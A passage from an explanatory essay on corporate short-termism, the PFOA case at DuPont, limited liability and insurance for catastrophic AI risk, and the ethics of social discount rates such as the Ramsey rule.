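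Cancelling a research project can benefit shareholders but harm society, because much of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will earn the company $95 million in present value. Rivals who build on the discovery, and customers who would have paid more than the price, gain another $30 million. A manager who enjoys research would approve the project, but one under pressure to hit an earnings target would not. Cancelling it saves shareholders $5 million and costs society as a whole $25 million.

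Most of the social loss in Terry's estimates is therefore an externality, even though Terry calls all of it short-termism. A board that cared only about shareholders over the next century would still want some pressure to meet earnings targets. The result also depends on the spillovers from research being beneficial. If a company's research endangers outsiders, the same pressure would protect them by reducing that research.

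The reliability of the figures depends largely on the managers' bias, which Terry infers from the data and doesn't observe. In Terry's model, results crowd just above the forecast because boards are restraining managers who overspend. Stein's mechanism would also produce this crowding but would harm shareholders, and Terry accepts that some of the pressure probably does come from capital markets in this way. The evidence that managers respond to pressure is therefore stronger than the evidence that shareholders benefit from it. When Terry varied the model's assumptions and data, the gain in company value ranged from 0.4% to 1.7%, the loss of growth from about 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points a year, and the loss of welfare from 0.4% to 1.5%.

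### Whether reporting less often would help

If quarterly results create the pressure, reporting less often might relieve it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed quarterly income reports in 1946 and 1952 but dropped the idea both times after opposition. It required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970, according to accounting researchers in their *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026).

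Some companies already reported more often than the rules required, so each rule change forced only the others to adjust. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam used this difference to compare companies that began reporting more often between 1950 and 1970 with companies that did not. They found a large fall in investment at the first group relative to the second. More frequent reporting could also have reduced investment by curbing wasteful spending by managers, but they concluded that short-sighted management fitted the evidence best.

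The United Kingdom made quarterly reporting compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. About 91% of UK companies still reported quarterly through the end of 2015, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. By 2017, however, about 40% of the hundred largest companies on the London exchange had moved to half-yearly reports. The consultancy Stout cites a 2017 study by Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shiva Rajgopal that found no statistically significant rise in investment after the requirement ended.

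The British result is weaker evidence against the American one than it first appears. The UK had required only short updates, which could be largely descriptive, while the United States requires full quarterly accounts. Most British companies also kept publishing updates after the requirement ended, so ending it couldn't have changed much. Stein's model suggests one possible reason they continued, which is that investors may suspect a company that stops reporting on its own has something to hide.

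In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting US companies tick a box on their annual report to file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). Quarterly reporting would remain the default. President Trump had called for the change in September 2025, saying it would help companies focus on the long term. The change was still only a proposal on 24 November 2026, when a group of professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reports and understates the harms.

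Organisations that speak for long-term investors disagree about the SEC's proposal to replace quarterly reporting. FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that encourages companies and investors to focus on the long term, calls it a meaningful step against short-termism. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) opposes it on behalf of pension funds, endowments and other investors with about $5.2 trillion in assets. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR, 2026) also wants to keep quarterly reports, arguing in its comment letter that any short-termism probably comes from a complex mix of market forces that less frequent reporting may not affect.

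The SEC's proposal would probably leave most of the pressure in place. Companies usually announce their profits in a press release before they file the full quarterly report. The accounting researchers cite a study of more than 240,000 filings from 1996 to 2006, in which share prices barely moved when the quarterly report followed such an announcement. The proposal would remove the report, but companies could keep making the announcement, and Cohen and colleagues expect many of them to do so at first. As long as they do, analysts will be able to forecast quarterly profits and managers will still have a quarterly target to meet.

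Less frequent reporting could also make some long-term decisions worse. In its economic analysis, the SEC cites theoretical work in which frequent reporting can make managers short-sighted but discourages them from starting projects that lose money. With longer gaps between reports, a bad investment can grow for months before shareholders notice it.

### What happens when executives' shares vest

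In Stein's model, the damage depends on how much managers care about today's share price, which their pay strongly influences. Companies pay senior executives largely in shares and in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. These usually vest over several years. A chief executive might receive 300,000 shares, of which 100,000 vest each January for three years. Executives can't sell the shares until they vest. Many sell them afterwards, so the share price matters most to them around the time of vesting.

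In the earlier example, the manager gave today's share price a weight of one-fifth. If a large block of shares is about to vest and the weight rises to one-third, the manager borrows $20 million instead of $10 million from future profit. The loss to the company rises from $5 million to $20 million, because each further dollar borrowed costs more than the last.

Testing this is difficult because a board may change an executive's pay for the same reasons that it changes investment. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen avoided much of this problem by looking at the shares and options due to vest in a given quarter. Boards had mostly set the vesting dates several years earlier, when they could hardly have known what investment opportunities the company would have that quarter.

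Growth in R&D and capital spending was lower in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares and options vested. Companies also gave more optimistic profit guidance in those quarters. In a 2013 version of the paper, which measured vesting over a year, R&D growth was lower at a company at the 75th percentile for vesting shares than at one at the 25th. The difference was 0.11% of total assets, or 37% of average R&D growth.

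Vesting dates can still coincide with other events, such as the end of a three-year plan that began when the board granted the shares. Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner avoided this overlap in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020) by studying an accounting change. In the mid-2000s, hundreds of companies let options vest early because a new US rule would soon require them to deduct the cost of unvested options from reported profit. The rule took effect at different times for different companies, depending on when their financial years ended, which had little to do with their investment plans. Chief executives whose options vested early cut investment, reported higher short-term profits and then sold more shares.

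Neither result proves that the lost investment was worth making, and a defender of Terry's view could say that vesting shares made executives more careful with money. Edmans, Fang and Allen Huang offer some evidence against that in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (2022). Companies were more likely to buy back shares or announce an acquisition when the chief executive had more shares vesting. The more shares the chief executive had vesting, the lower the company's stock returns were over the two to three years after a buyback and the four years after an acquisition. If vesting had made executives more careful, those decisions should have turned out better.

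### How long executives stay

Even patient executives rarely stay long enough to see a distant harm. In Terry's data, about 12.3% of chief executives and finance chiefs leave each year, which implies an average stay of roughly eight years. If that rate held, 27% of them would still be in the job after ten years, 2% after thirty and about one in 700 after fifty. In the earlier pond example, the company would have about six chief executives between the decision on the lining and the leak. Doubling a four-year vesting period to eight years would cover less than a fifth of that time.

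A leak that happens after an executive sells their last share can still lose them money. If investors already expect the company to pay for the leak, its shares are worth less today, and an executive who sells next year bears part of the loss. Buyers of leasehold homes take distant years into account in the same way when they decide what to pay. But investors must know that the pond is unlined, and an outside shareholder is unlikely to learn that about one waste pond. A harm that investors don't know about doesn't lower the price the executive gets for the shares.

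### The case that short-termism is overstated

In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), the economist Steven Kaplan notes that critics were already accusing US companies of neglecting the long term around 1980. If they had been right, corporate profits should have suffered by the 1990s or 2000s, but profits were near record highs when he wrote. Kaplan also argues that short-sighted listed companies would have left many good long-term projects to other investors. Venture capital funds, which back young companies for up to a decade, should then have earned exceptional returns. They did in the 1990s, but mostly not afterwards.

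Roe's book *Missing the Target* (2022) applies similar tests to the whole economy. US spending on R&D has been rising, which is hard to explain if the stock market punishes it. Investors have given some of their highest valuations to technology companies whose profits lay far in the future. Investment in plant and equipment has weakened in the US, but also in rich countries where stock markets have less influence over companies. Fortune (2025) makes the argument more simply, noting that Amazon, Google and Meta all report quarterly and still spend billions of dollars a year on speculative long-term projects.

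In *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* (2019), Jesse Fried and Charles Wang examine the complaint that companies give their cash to shareholders instead of investing it. From 2007 to 2016, companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms paid out about 96% of their profits through dividends and share buybacks. Fried and Wang show that this figure leaves out the value of new shares that companies issue to investors and employees. Once they subtracted this and included smaller listed companies, net payouts came to about 41% of profits, which left plenty for investment. Shareholders can also put the cash they receive into younger companies that need it more.

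Studies comparing investment by listed and unlisted companies have produced conflicting results. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found that listed US companies invest less than similar unlisted ones and respond less to new opportunities. Naomi Feldman and colleagues used US tax returns in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021) and found that listed companies invest more, especially in R&D.

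The sceptics have a strong case against the claim that short-termism is ruining companies or depriving the economy of investment, but their evidence is much weaker against a distortion of the size that Terry estimates. Nobody could see a loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year in national figures that move by whole points from one year to the next, and R&D can rise for decades while remaining a few per cent below what it would otherwise have been. Terry's model also predicts high profits, since the pressure raises the value of companies. Terry tested one objection the sceptics could raise, that private companies may do the research that listed ones drop. When unlisted companies without the same pressure did part of the R&D in the model, the estimated loss fell only slightly, from 0.047 to 0.039 points.

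### From quarters to decades

The measured effects of targets and vesting all appear within a few years. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen studied investment in the quarter when shares vest, and Terry counted patents over four years. In its analysis of half-yearly reporting, the SEC says the reporting schedule is less likely to affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and that the design of executive pay may matter more.

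Pressure from earnings targets has, on average, far less effect than a hurdle rate on decisions about a harm fifty years away. If that pressure raised the perceived cost of the $1 million pond lining by 2.4%, as it does for R&D in Terry's model, the lining's rate of return would fall from 4.71% to 4.66%. That would change the decision only at a company that was already almost indifferent between lining the pond and leaving it unlined.

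Averages can conceal what managers do when they are one cent short of the forecast in the last week of the quarter. Cancelling the lining would help such a manager little, since the company would spread its cost over many years. Cutting inspectors' wages, groundwater tests or safety research would help more, because those costs are deducted from the current quarter's profit. Some evidence suggests that managers do cut this kind of protection. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found higher rates of workplace injury and illness at US companies that met or just beat their forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Jake Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern for toxic emissions in *Meet, Beat, and Pollute* (2022). Both studies observe these harms in the year of the target, not decades later.

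Short delays might add up to a long one. Putting off a groundwater test by three months hardly matters when the leak is fifty years away, but a company could use the same reasoning in each of the 200 quarters before then. In Stein's model, managers never stop borrowing from future earnings, because the first one to stop would report disappointing profits. Terry's results for R&D are more reassuring, since the cuts at companies that just met their forecasts did not persist. However, managers who enjoy R&D push to restore its budget, and there may be nobody who does that for groundwater tests.

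Terry's growth estimate matters over decades, since an economy that grows at 2.047% a year is about 2.3% larger after fifty years than one that grows at 2%. The 1.1% welfare figure gives less weight to this later gain because Terry's model includes pure time preference. The model's settings imply a rate of about 1.9% a year, so wellbeing in fifty years counts for about 39% as much as the same wellbeing today. Someone who rejects pure time preference would therefore regard the lost growth as a bigger loss than Terry reports.

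Kaplan's argument covers several decades, long enough for neglect to show up in a company's results. But Kaplan judges companies by their profits, which are higher if other people pay for the harm the companies cause.

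## Delayed harms that companies never pay for

How much of a distant harm enters a company's calculation depends on how much the company expects to pay, and when.

Suppose a company's waste will do $10 billion of damage in forty years. A court could order the company to pay for all of it, but by then the company will have only $2 billion of assets, so it can pay no more than that. There is also only a one-in-ten chance that the victims will trace the damage to the company, sue and win, which lowers the expected payment to $200 million. At a discount rate of 8%, that has a present value of about $9.2 million. The expected cost to the company is

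p × min(L, A) / (1 + r)^T

where p is the chance that a court holds the company liable, L the damages, A the company's assets when payment falls due, r the discount rate and T the delay in years. The expression min(L, A) means the smaller of the two sums. A company that cared only about this cost would spend at most $9.2 million to prevent $10 billion of harm.

| Why the company counts less than the full harm | Divides the harm by |
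|---|---|
| It has $2 billion to pay damages of $10 billion | 5 |
| It has a 10% chance of being liable | 10 |
| It discounts at 8% for forty years | 21.7 |

Discounting reduces the weight of the harm most in this case, but a public agency using a 2% rate would also divide a harm forty years away by 2.2. The company's 8% rate divides it by a further factor of about 10, as does the low chance of liability. If the delay were only ten years, discounting at 8% would divide the harm by 2.2 and matter least of the three factors. A one-in-ten chance of liability reduces the weight of a harm as much as thirty years of discounting at 8%.

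Even a company that did not discount future costs would spend only $200 million to prevent the $10 billion of harm. If nobody could ever trace the damage to the company, or if the company would have no assets left, its expected cost would be zero at any discount rate.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

The American chemical company DuPont faced a choice of this kind in 1984. Later lawsuits made thousands of its internal documents public, and Shapira and Zingales (2026) use them in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to reconstruct what the company knew and what its options would have cost. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the surrounding air, land and water.

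By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood. By the end of the 1970s DuPont knew that PFOA doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told it about a study in which exposed rat fetuses developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or the nearby community.

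In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water near the plant and found PFOA in it. That May the heads of the company's business units met to discuss what to do. They understood that the medical and legal departments favoured giving up PFOA. They could also keep using it, with or without building an incinerator to cut emissions. DuPont did nothing about the emissions and more than doubled production.

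The documents don't prove that senior managers consciously decided to harm anyone. A memo on the meeting records a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure, though it omits important findings. The managers were uncertain how great the danger was, but the company also avoided finding out more. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

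In 2012 an independent panel of scientists linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. About 3,500 of the 70,000 people who had been drinking the contaminated water had at least one of these diseases, though some would have fallen ill anyway.

### Why polluting may have paid

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, for a total present value of $18.8 million in 1984. Shapira and Zingales put the harm at $369 million, a deliberately low estimate that covers only medical costs and deaths from the six diseases among those 70,000 people. The incinerator would have been worth building for society even if it had prevented only a tenth of that harm.

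DuPont's own costs came much later. It paid a $200,000 state fine in 1997, agreed to settlements worth about $474 million in 2005, and paid $670 million in 2017 to settle the personal injury cases. The payments total about $1.14 billion. Shapira and Zingales discount them at 9.8%, the rate on three-month government debt in 1984, to a present value of around $100 million.

If DuPont had been certain to pay, the incinerator would have been worth its cost even for shareholders. It was not worth it for them if the chance of detection was below about 19%, which is the cost of the incinerator divided by the present value of the payments. Shapira and Zingales gave the same figure in a 2017 account of their research. Discounting at the rate on ten-year government debt, 13.5% at the time of the meeting, suits such distant payments better and would raise the break-even chance to about 27%.

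The $18.8 million figure is based on the incinerator running forever, which would cost an infinite amount without discounting. To show the effect of discounting, the table instead uses an incinerator that runs until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA. Its running costs rise by 4.2% a year, the inflation rate people expected in 1984.

| | Discounted to 1984 | Not discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the incinerator until 2013 | $15 million | $58 million |
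| DuPont's payments up to 2017 | $97 million | $1.14 billion |
| Break-even chance of detection | 16% | 5% |

Discounting divides the payments by about twelve, but it also divides the incinerator's cost by almost four, since most of that cost lay in the future too. It therefore raises the break-even chance of detection about threefold, from 5% to 16%. The discount rate affected which choice was better for shareholders only if the chance of detection was between those two figures. Below 5%, polluting would have been better even for a company that didn't discount at all.

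Nobody knows what chance DuPont's managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19%, because the eventual payments depended on four unlikely events:

- A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the victims' case.
- DuPont staff wrote candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
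- The victims' lawyers used $70 million of settlement money to fund a huge health study.

If each event had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time, though DuPont might also have lost in some other way, or paid a smaller sum if one of the four hadn't happened. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered companies reduced penalties for reporting chemical risks late. It received about 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies had evidently been withholding a great deal, so it would have been reasonable to believe that the chance of liability was below 16%.

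The delay also helped DuPont in ways the discount rate doesn't capture, and the company worked to prolong it. One of its lawyers held workshops on what not to write down about PFOA, and executives had to return numbered copies of a 1994 memo for shredding. By the time the national press took an interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired.

DuPont's choice to pollute was not necessarily short-termism in the strict sense. Shapira and Zingales assume that the manager cares only about shareholders' long-run interests, and even such a manager could have made that choice.

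### What the companies have paid since 2017

PFOA is one of a large family of long-lasting chemicals called PFAS, and the bills for PFAS pollution have grown since 2017. DuPont and two companies spun off from it, Chemours and Corteva, agreed to pay $1.19 billion over contaminated public drinking water, according to The American Bazaar. Reuters' *New Jersey’s $2.5 billion ‘forever chemicals’ settlements with DuPont, 3M, others win* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge approved New Jersey's settlements with those three companies and 3M, worth more than $2.5 billion. 3M's share was $450 million, according to WHYY's *New Jersey reaches billion-dollar PFAS settlement with DuPont, Chemours, Corteva*.

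Chemours agreed to pay $450 million over illegal discharges, according to the Associated Press' *US says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450M to settle 'forever chemicals'* (2026). Reports differ on the size of North Carolina's September 2026 settlement with Chemours, DuPont and Corteva. Law360's *DuPont, Spinoffs Ink Historic $590M PFAS Deal In NC* puts it at $590 million, while Claims Journal's *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (2026) puts it at $455 million.

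In November 2026, 3M agreed to pay up to $7.35 billion over nine years for injuries linked to firefighting foam, according to Law360's *3M Inks $7.35B Deal To Settle Most PFAS Foam Claims*. In 2017, Shapira and Zingales had cited 3M's escape from heavy liability as a reason to think DuPont's bet was reasonable, and the settlement weakens that part of their argument.

At the higher North Carolina figure, DuPont and its successors have agreed to pay about $4.3 billion on top of the original $1.14 billion. Even if they paid all the 2026 settlements at once, the present value of the extra $4.3 billion in 1984 would have been about $92 million, slightly less than that of the first $1.14 billion. Including the extra payments would lower the break-even chance of detection from 16% to 8%. Without discounting, it would fall from 5% to 1%.

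This overstates the change, because most of the later claims concern other sites and chemicals, and an incinerator in West Virginia would not have prevented them. The new payments matter more for decisions made today, because chemical executives now have good reason to expect that someone will discover a persistent pollutant and that the bill will be large.

### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

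DuPont was rich enough to pay what it owed, but many companies that cause great harm are not. Limited liability lets people invest in businesses they can't supervise, because they can lose only the money they put in. But if a company owes its victims more than it owns, the victims can't claim the shareholders' homes or savings.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full damages a court awards against it. Such a party has too little reason to prevent the harm or insure against it.

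Suppose a company with $1 billion of assets has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage. A $20 million safety system would halve that chance. It would reduce the expected harm by $50 million but the company's expected payment by only $5 million, so the company doesn't buy it. Raising the damages to $100 billion wouldn't change that decision, because the company could still pay only $1 billion. For the same reason, it has no financial incentive to choose a design whose failure would do less harm if that failure would still bankrupt it.

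The problem is smaller if the law excuses companies that take proper care. If the company had $3 billion of assets and always had to pay for accidents, installing the system would save it only $15 million in expected payments. If installing the system freed it from all liability, it would save $30 million and would install it. Under the same rule, with only $1 billion of assets, it would save $10 million and still would not install it.

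Companies can also reduce the assets available to victims. Shapira and Zingales note that a company can delay a judgment while paying large dividends. Reorganising a company may have a similar effect. DuPont moved the business responsible for PFOA into Chemours in 2015. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that New Jersey claimed DuPont did this to avoid responsibility for the pollution. Shapira and Zingales don't claim that this was the main reason for the move, and the judge in the personal injury cases warned that it would not necessarily protect DuPont. New Jersey's settlement includes a $475 million reserve in case any of the companies goes bankrupt or fails to pay.

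### Victims who can't act yet

DuPont took more care over its workers' exposure than its neighbours'. The managers at the 1984 meeting heard that workers' exposure was below the company's limits, but the memo doesn't include a limit for the community. Workers usually have higher exposure, which explains some of the difference. But workers can also strike, resign or complain to someone who knows what the chemical is. The neighbours could do little until a farming family's cattle died and the family sued.

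People who will be born decades from now can't sue, boycott, vote or strike when a company makes a decision that could harm them. They may be able to sue once they have been harmed, but by then witnesses may have died, records may be missing and a legal deadline may have passed. Medical monitoring claims, like those in West Virginia, let people sue before they fall ill, but only if they have already been exposed.

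Nobody could bring a claim after human extinction, so p in the formula is zero. Extinction would still wipe out the company's value and kill its executives and shareholders along with everyone else. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of $10 billion to its shareholders as investors. At $10 million per life, as in the pond example, the expected loss to the eight billion people now alive is $800 trillion, or 80,000 times as much, without counting anyone who would have lived later.

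Liability for smaller accidents could also reduce the risk of extinction if the same precautions help against both. For example, better security might prevent a costly theft of dangerous technology as well as one that leads to extinction. But liability gives a company no reason to pay for a precaution that helps only against extinction.

### Why insurance may not close the gap

Insurance can make up for a company's lack of assets, because the insurer's money is available to victims too. It also makes the company start paying before any harm occurs. If an AI company had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, a fair premium for full cover would be about $1 billion a year. The company could then save money immediately by convincing its insurer that it had become safer.

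In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

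Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The concern about insurance is still credible. In July 2026, insurers were already preparing to exclude AI risks from cover, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Anthropic's insurance also did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

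Without enough insurance, victims would depend on the company's own assets. Anthropic could list on the stock market at a value above $1 trillion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But much of that value comes from profits investors expect in the future. A catastrophe caused by Anthropic's models would probably destroy most of those profits, leaving victims with far less than $1 trillion to claim.

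### Whether regulation and reputation fill the gap

Regulation can make companies prevent harm that they don't expect to pay for. If the EPA had ordered DuPont to build the incinerator in 1984, the company would have had to pay for it immediately, whatever its chance of losing a lawsuit decades later. Fear of scandal might also restrain a company with a valuable reputation. Many experts doubt that the problem is large. In a 2022 survey of leading financial economists, 47% disagreed that profit maximisation creates significant negative externalities, and 30% agreed.

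For decades, regulation did little to stop DuPont. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, exempted chemicals already in use unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. Most of that evidence was in the companies' own files. DuPont reported PFOA under several different names, which made it harder for officials to connect the reports. When tests near the plant found PFOA above DuPont's own safety limit of 1 part per billion, the company raised the limit to 150 parts per billion.

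The rules are stricter now. Since 2016 the EPA has had to assess older chemicals as well as new ones, and it has adopted a PFOA limit of 4 parts per trillion. But enforcement can still be lenient. Law360's *DOJ's $450M PFAS Deal Win For Chemours* describes the 2026 federal settlement as a major win for the company, with a relatively small payout.

Reputation did even less to restrain the people who ran DuPont in 1984. Shapira and Zingales searched the press for the executives named in the documents and found that it linked only the chief medical officer to the scandal. They found no coverage that blamed any of the 1984 directors. Research reviewed by the economist Jonathan Karpoff shows more generally that companies lose little reputation when they harm outsiders rather than people they do business with. Reputation is a stronger check on harms that are immediate, concentrated and certain.

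DuPont is only one company, and lawsuits made its case unusually visible. When regulation or fear of scandal prevents pollution, there is no disaster to study. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its good reputation made it an unlikely offender. The case shows that lawsuits, regulation and reputation can all fail together, even at a respected company, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

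Lawsuits, the press and regulators eventually worked together against DuPont. Documents from the first lawsuit gave reporters a story, the coverage drew in the EPA, and the publicity encouraged more victims to sue. That process needed living victims and years to correct the mistake. To prevent extinction, regulators would have to act before there were any victims, and the companies they regulate might hold much of the evidence they need.

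## Whether it can be right to discount future people

Even if the law made companies pay for every harm they cause, they would still discount the payments for each year of delay. Whether that wrongs anyone depends on the reason for discounting. One reason is that people in fifty years may be richer, so losing $1,000 may hurt them less. Another is giving their wellbeing less weight because it comes later. Economists have a formula that separates the two reasons.

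### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a society gives up $1 of consumption per person today to have more next year. How much more does it need for the trade to be worthwhile?

The answer depends partly on how rich people will be. Economists often assume that an extra dollar adds wellbeing in proportion to

c^(−η)

where c is what a person already consumes in a year and η (the Greek letter eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much for someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much. When consumption per person grows at a rate g, a dollar next year does less good than a dollar today by a factor of (1 + g)^η.

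The society might also give next year's wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. The symbol δ (delta) stands for this rate of pure time preference. The society breaks even if it gets back 1 + r dollars next year, where

1 + r = (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^η

For small rates, this is very close to

r = δ + ηg

The social discount rate is the rate of pure time preference plus η times the growth rate. All the rates are adjusted for inflation.

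The formula is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who studied how much of its income a nation should save in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He showed that on the best path the value of an extra unit of consumption falls each year by r − δ, where r is the interest rate. If that value falls by ηg a year because people are getting richer, then r − δ = ηg, which is equivalent to the formula.

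The ηg part adjusts the value of money for how rich future people will be. With growth of 2% and η at 1, people in fifty years will be about 2.7 times as rich, and a $1,000 loss will hurt them about as much as a $370 loss hurts people today. If they were poorer than us, g would be negative and the same loss would count for more than it does now. The economist Kenneth Arrow calls this part of the rule fairly uncontroversial in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995). The argument is over δ, which would give the same pain less weight in fifty years even if the person who felt it were no richer than people today.

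### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) notes that he discounted at 1.4%, a much lower rate than traditional climate models used. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, used a long-term rate of 4.5% in his own analysis. He replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that Stern's case for immediate, sharp cuts in emissions depended on a discount rate close to zero.

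| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Loss of value of extra money (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Social discount rate (δ + ηg) | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Weight of the same wellbeing in 100 years | 90% | 23% |
| Present value of $1 billion of harm in 100 years | $249 million | $12 million |

Stern's 0.1% covers only the chance that humanity dies out, so he included no pure time preference, as the philosopher Andreas Mogensen explains in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022). Stern chose his values on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus chose his so that the formula would roughly match actual investment returns. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) treats these ethical and market-based approaches as the two dominant ways to set social discount rates.

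Disagreement about whether future people matter less explains under half of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, although people often describe the dispute in those terms. The rates differ by 3.1 percentage points, of which 1.4 come from δ and 1.7 from ηg. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and kept everything else, his rate would have been 3.1%, and the $1 billion of harm would have had a present value of about $47 million. Someone can therefore reject pure time preference completely and still discount money at a fairly steep rate.

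### What experts recommend

For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues contacted 627 scholars who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked each to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects with effects more than a century away. They used 197 responses, of which 185 included figures.

| | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest |
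|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% and 8% |
| Loss of value of extra money (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 and 5 |
| Growth (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% and 5% |
| Recommended social discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0% and 10% |

The most common answer for δ was zero, and 38% of the experts put it at 0.1% or less. They agreed more about the overall discount rate than about its components. Over three-quarters found a rate of 2% acceptable, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

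Most of the experts did not arrive at their recommended rates by applying the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own values into the formula, the average was about 3.5%, more than a percentage point above the average recommendation. The experts' comments help explain the difference. Some pointed out that growth is uncertain, which is a reason to save more in case later people turn out poor. Others noted that growth makes some things, such as unspoiled land, scarcer and so more valuable over time. These experts recommended rates almost a percentage point lower than the rest did.

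Companies use much higher rates. A 15% hurdle rate is about 12.7% after 2% inflation. To get that from the Ramsey rule with the survey's median values for η and g, δ would have to be about 11%, which is higher than any expert's answer. The comparison is unfair to a company deciding whether to open a shop, because its hurdle rate includes compensation for risk and the survey asked for a risk-free rate. It is fairer when the company applies the same hurdle rate to a harm that is certain to happen.

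### The case against pure time preference

Utilitarians judge actions by the total happiness they produce, so they have to decide whose happiness to include. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He allowed later people's interests to count for less only to the extent that our effects on them, and their existence, are less certain. This exception adjusts for probability, so it doesn't reduce the weight of a harm that is certain to happen in two centuries.

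Ramsey was harsher, writing that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Nordhaus attributed Stern's position to this British utilitarian tradition, but Mogensen points out that critics of utilitarianism hold it too. John Rawls, probably the best known of them, saw no grounds for pure time preference. Simon Caney, another critic, argues that a person's place in time doesn't make them more deserving or their needs more pressing, so it should not change what others owe them.

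The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit set out the argument in a 1992 essay, *Against the Social Discount Rate*. They mainly argue that time is correlated with things that matter, such as uncertainty and wealth, but doesn't matter in itself. They ask readers to imagine turning 21 and learning that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second dessert. Distance in space is correlated with many of the same things as time. We usually know less about how our actions affect people far away, but we account for that by asking how likely a death is, and nobody proposes discounting it by a fixed percentage for every mile. Cowen and Parfit think we should treat time the same way.

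Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that at a constant discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. The number works out to about 37 billion, several times the number of people now alive. If a company put the same dollar value on every death and discounted at 15%, one death this year would outweigh the deaths of eight billion people 164 years from now.

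A defender of discounting could reply that nobody has to use 5% for five centuries. Some governments use lower rates for more distant years, and many of the experts in the survey brought up declining rates. At a constant 1%, one death now would still outweigh a billion later ones, but only if they were more than about 2,100 years away. But a defender who chooses 1% only because the result at 5% is intolerable has accepted that the result matters, and still has to justify using 1%.

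### Closer ties to people nearer in time

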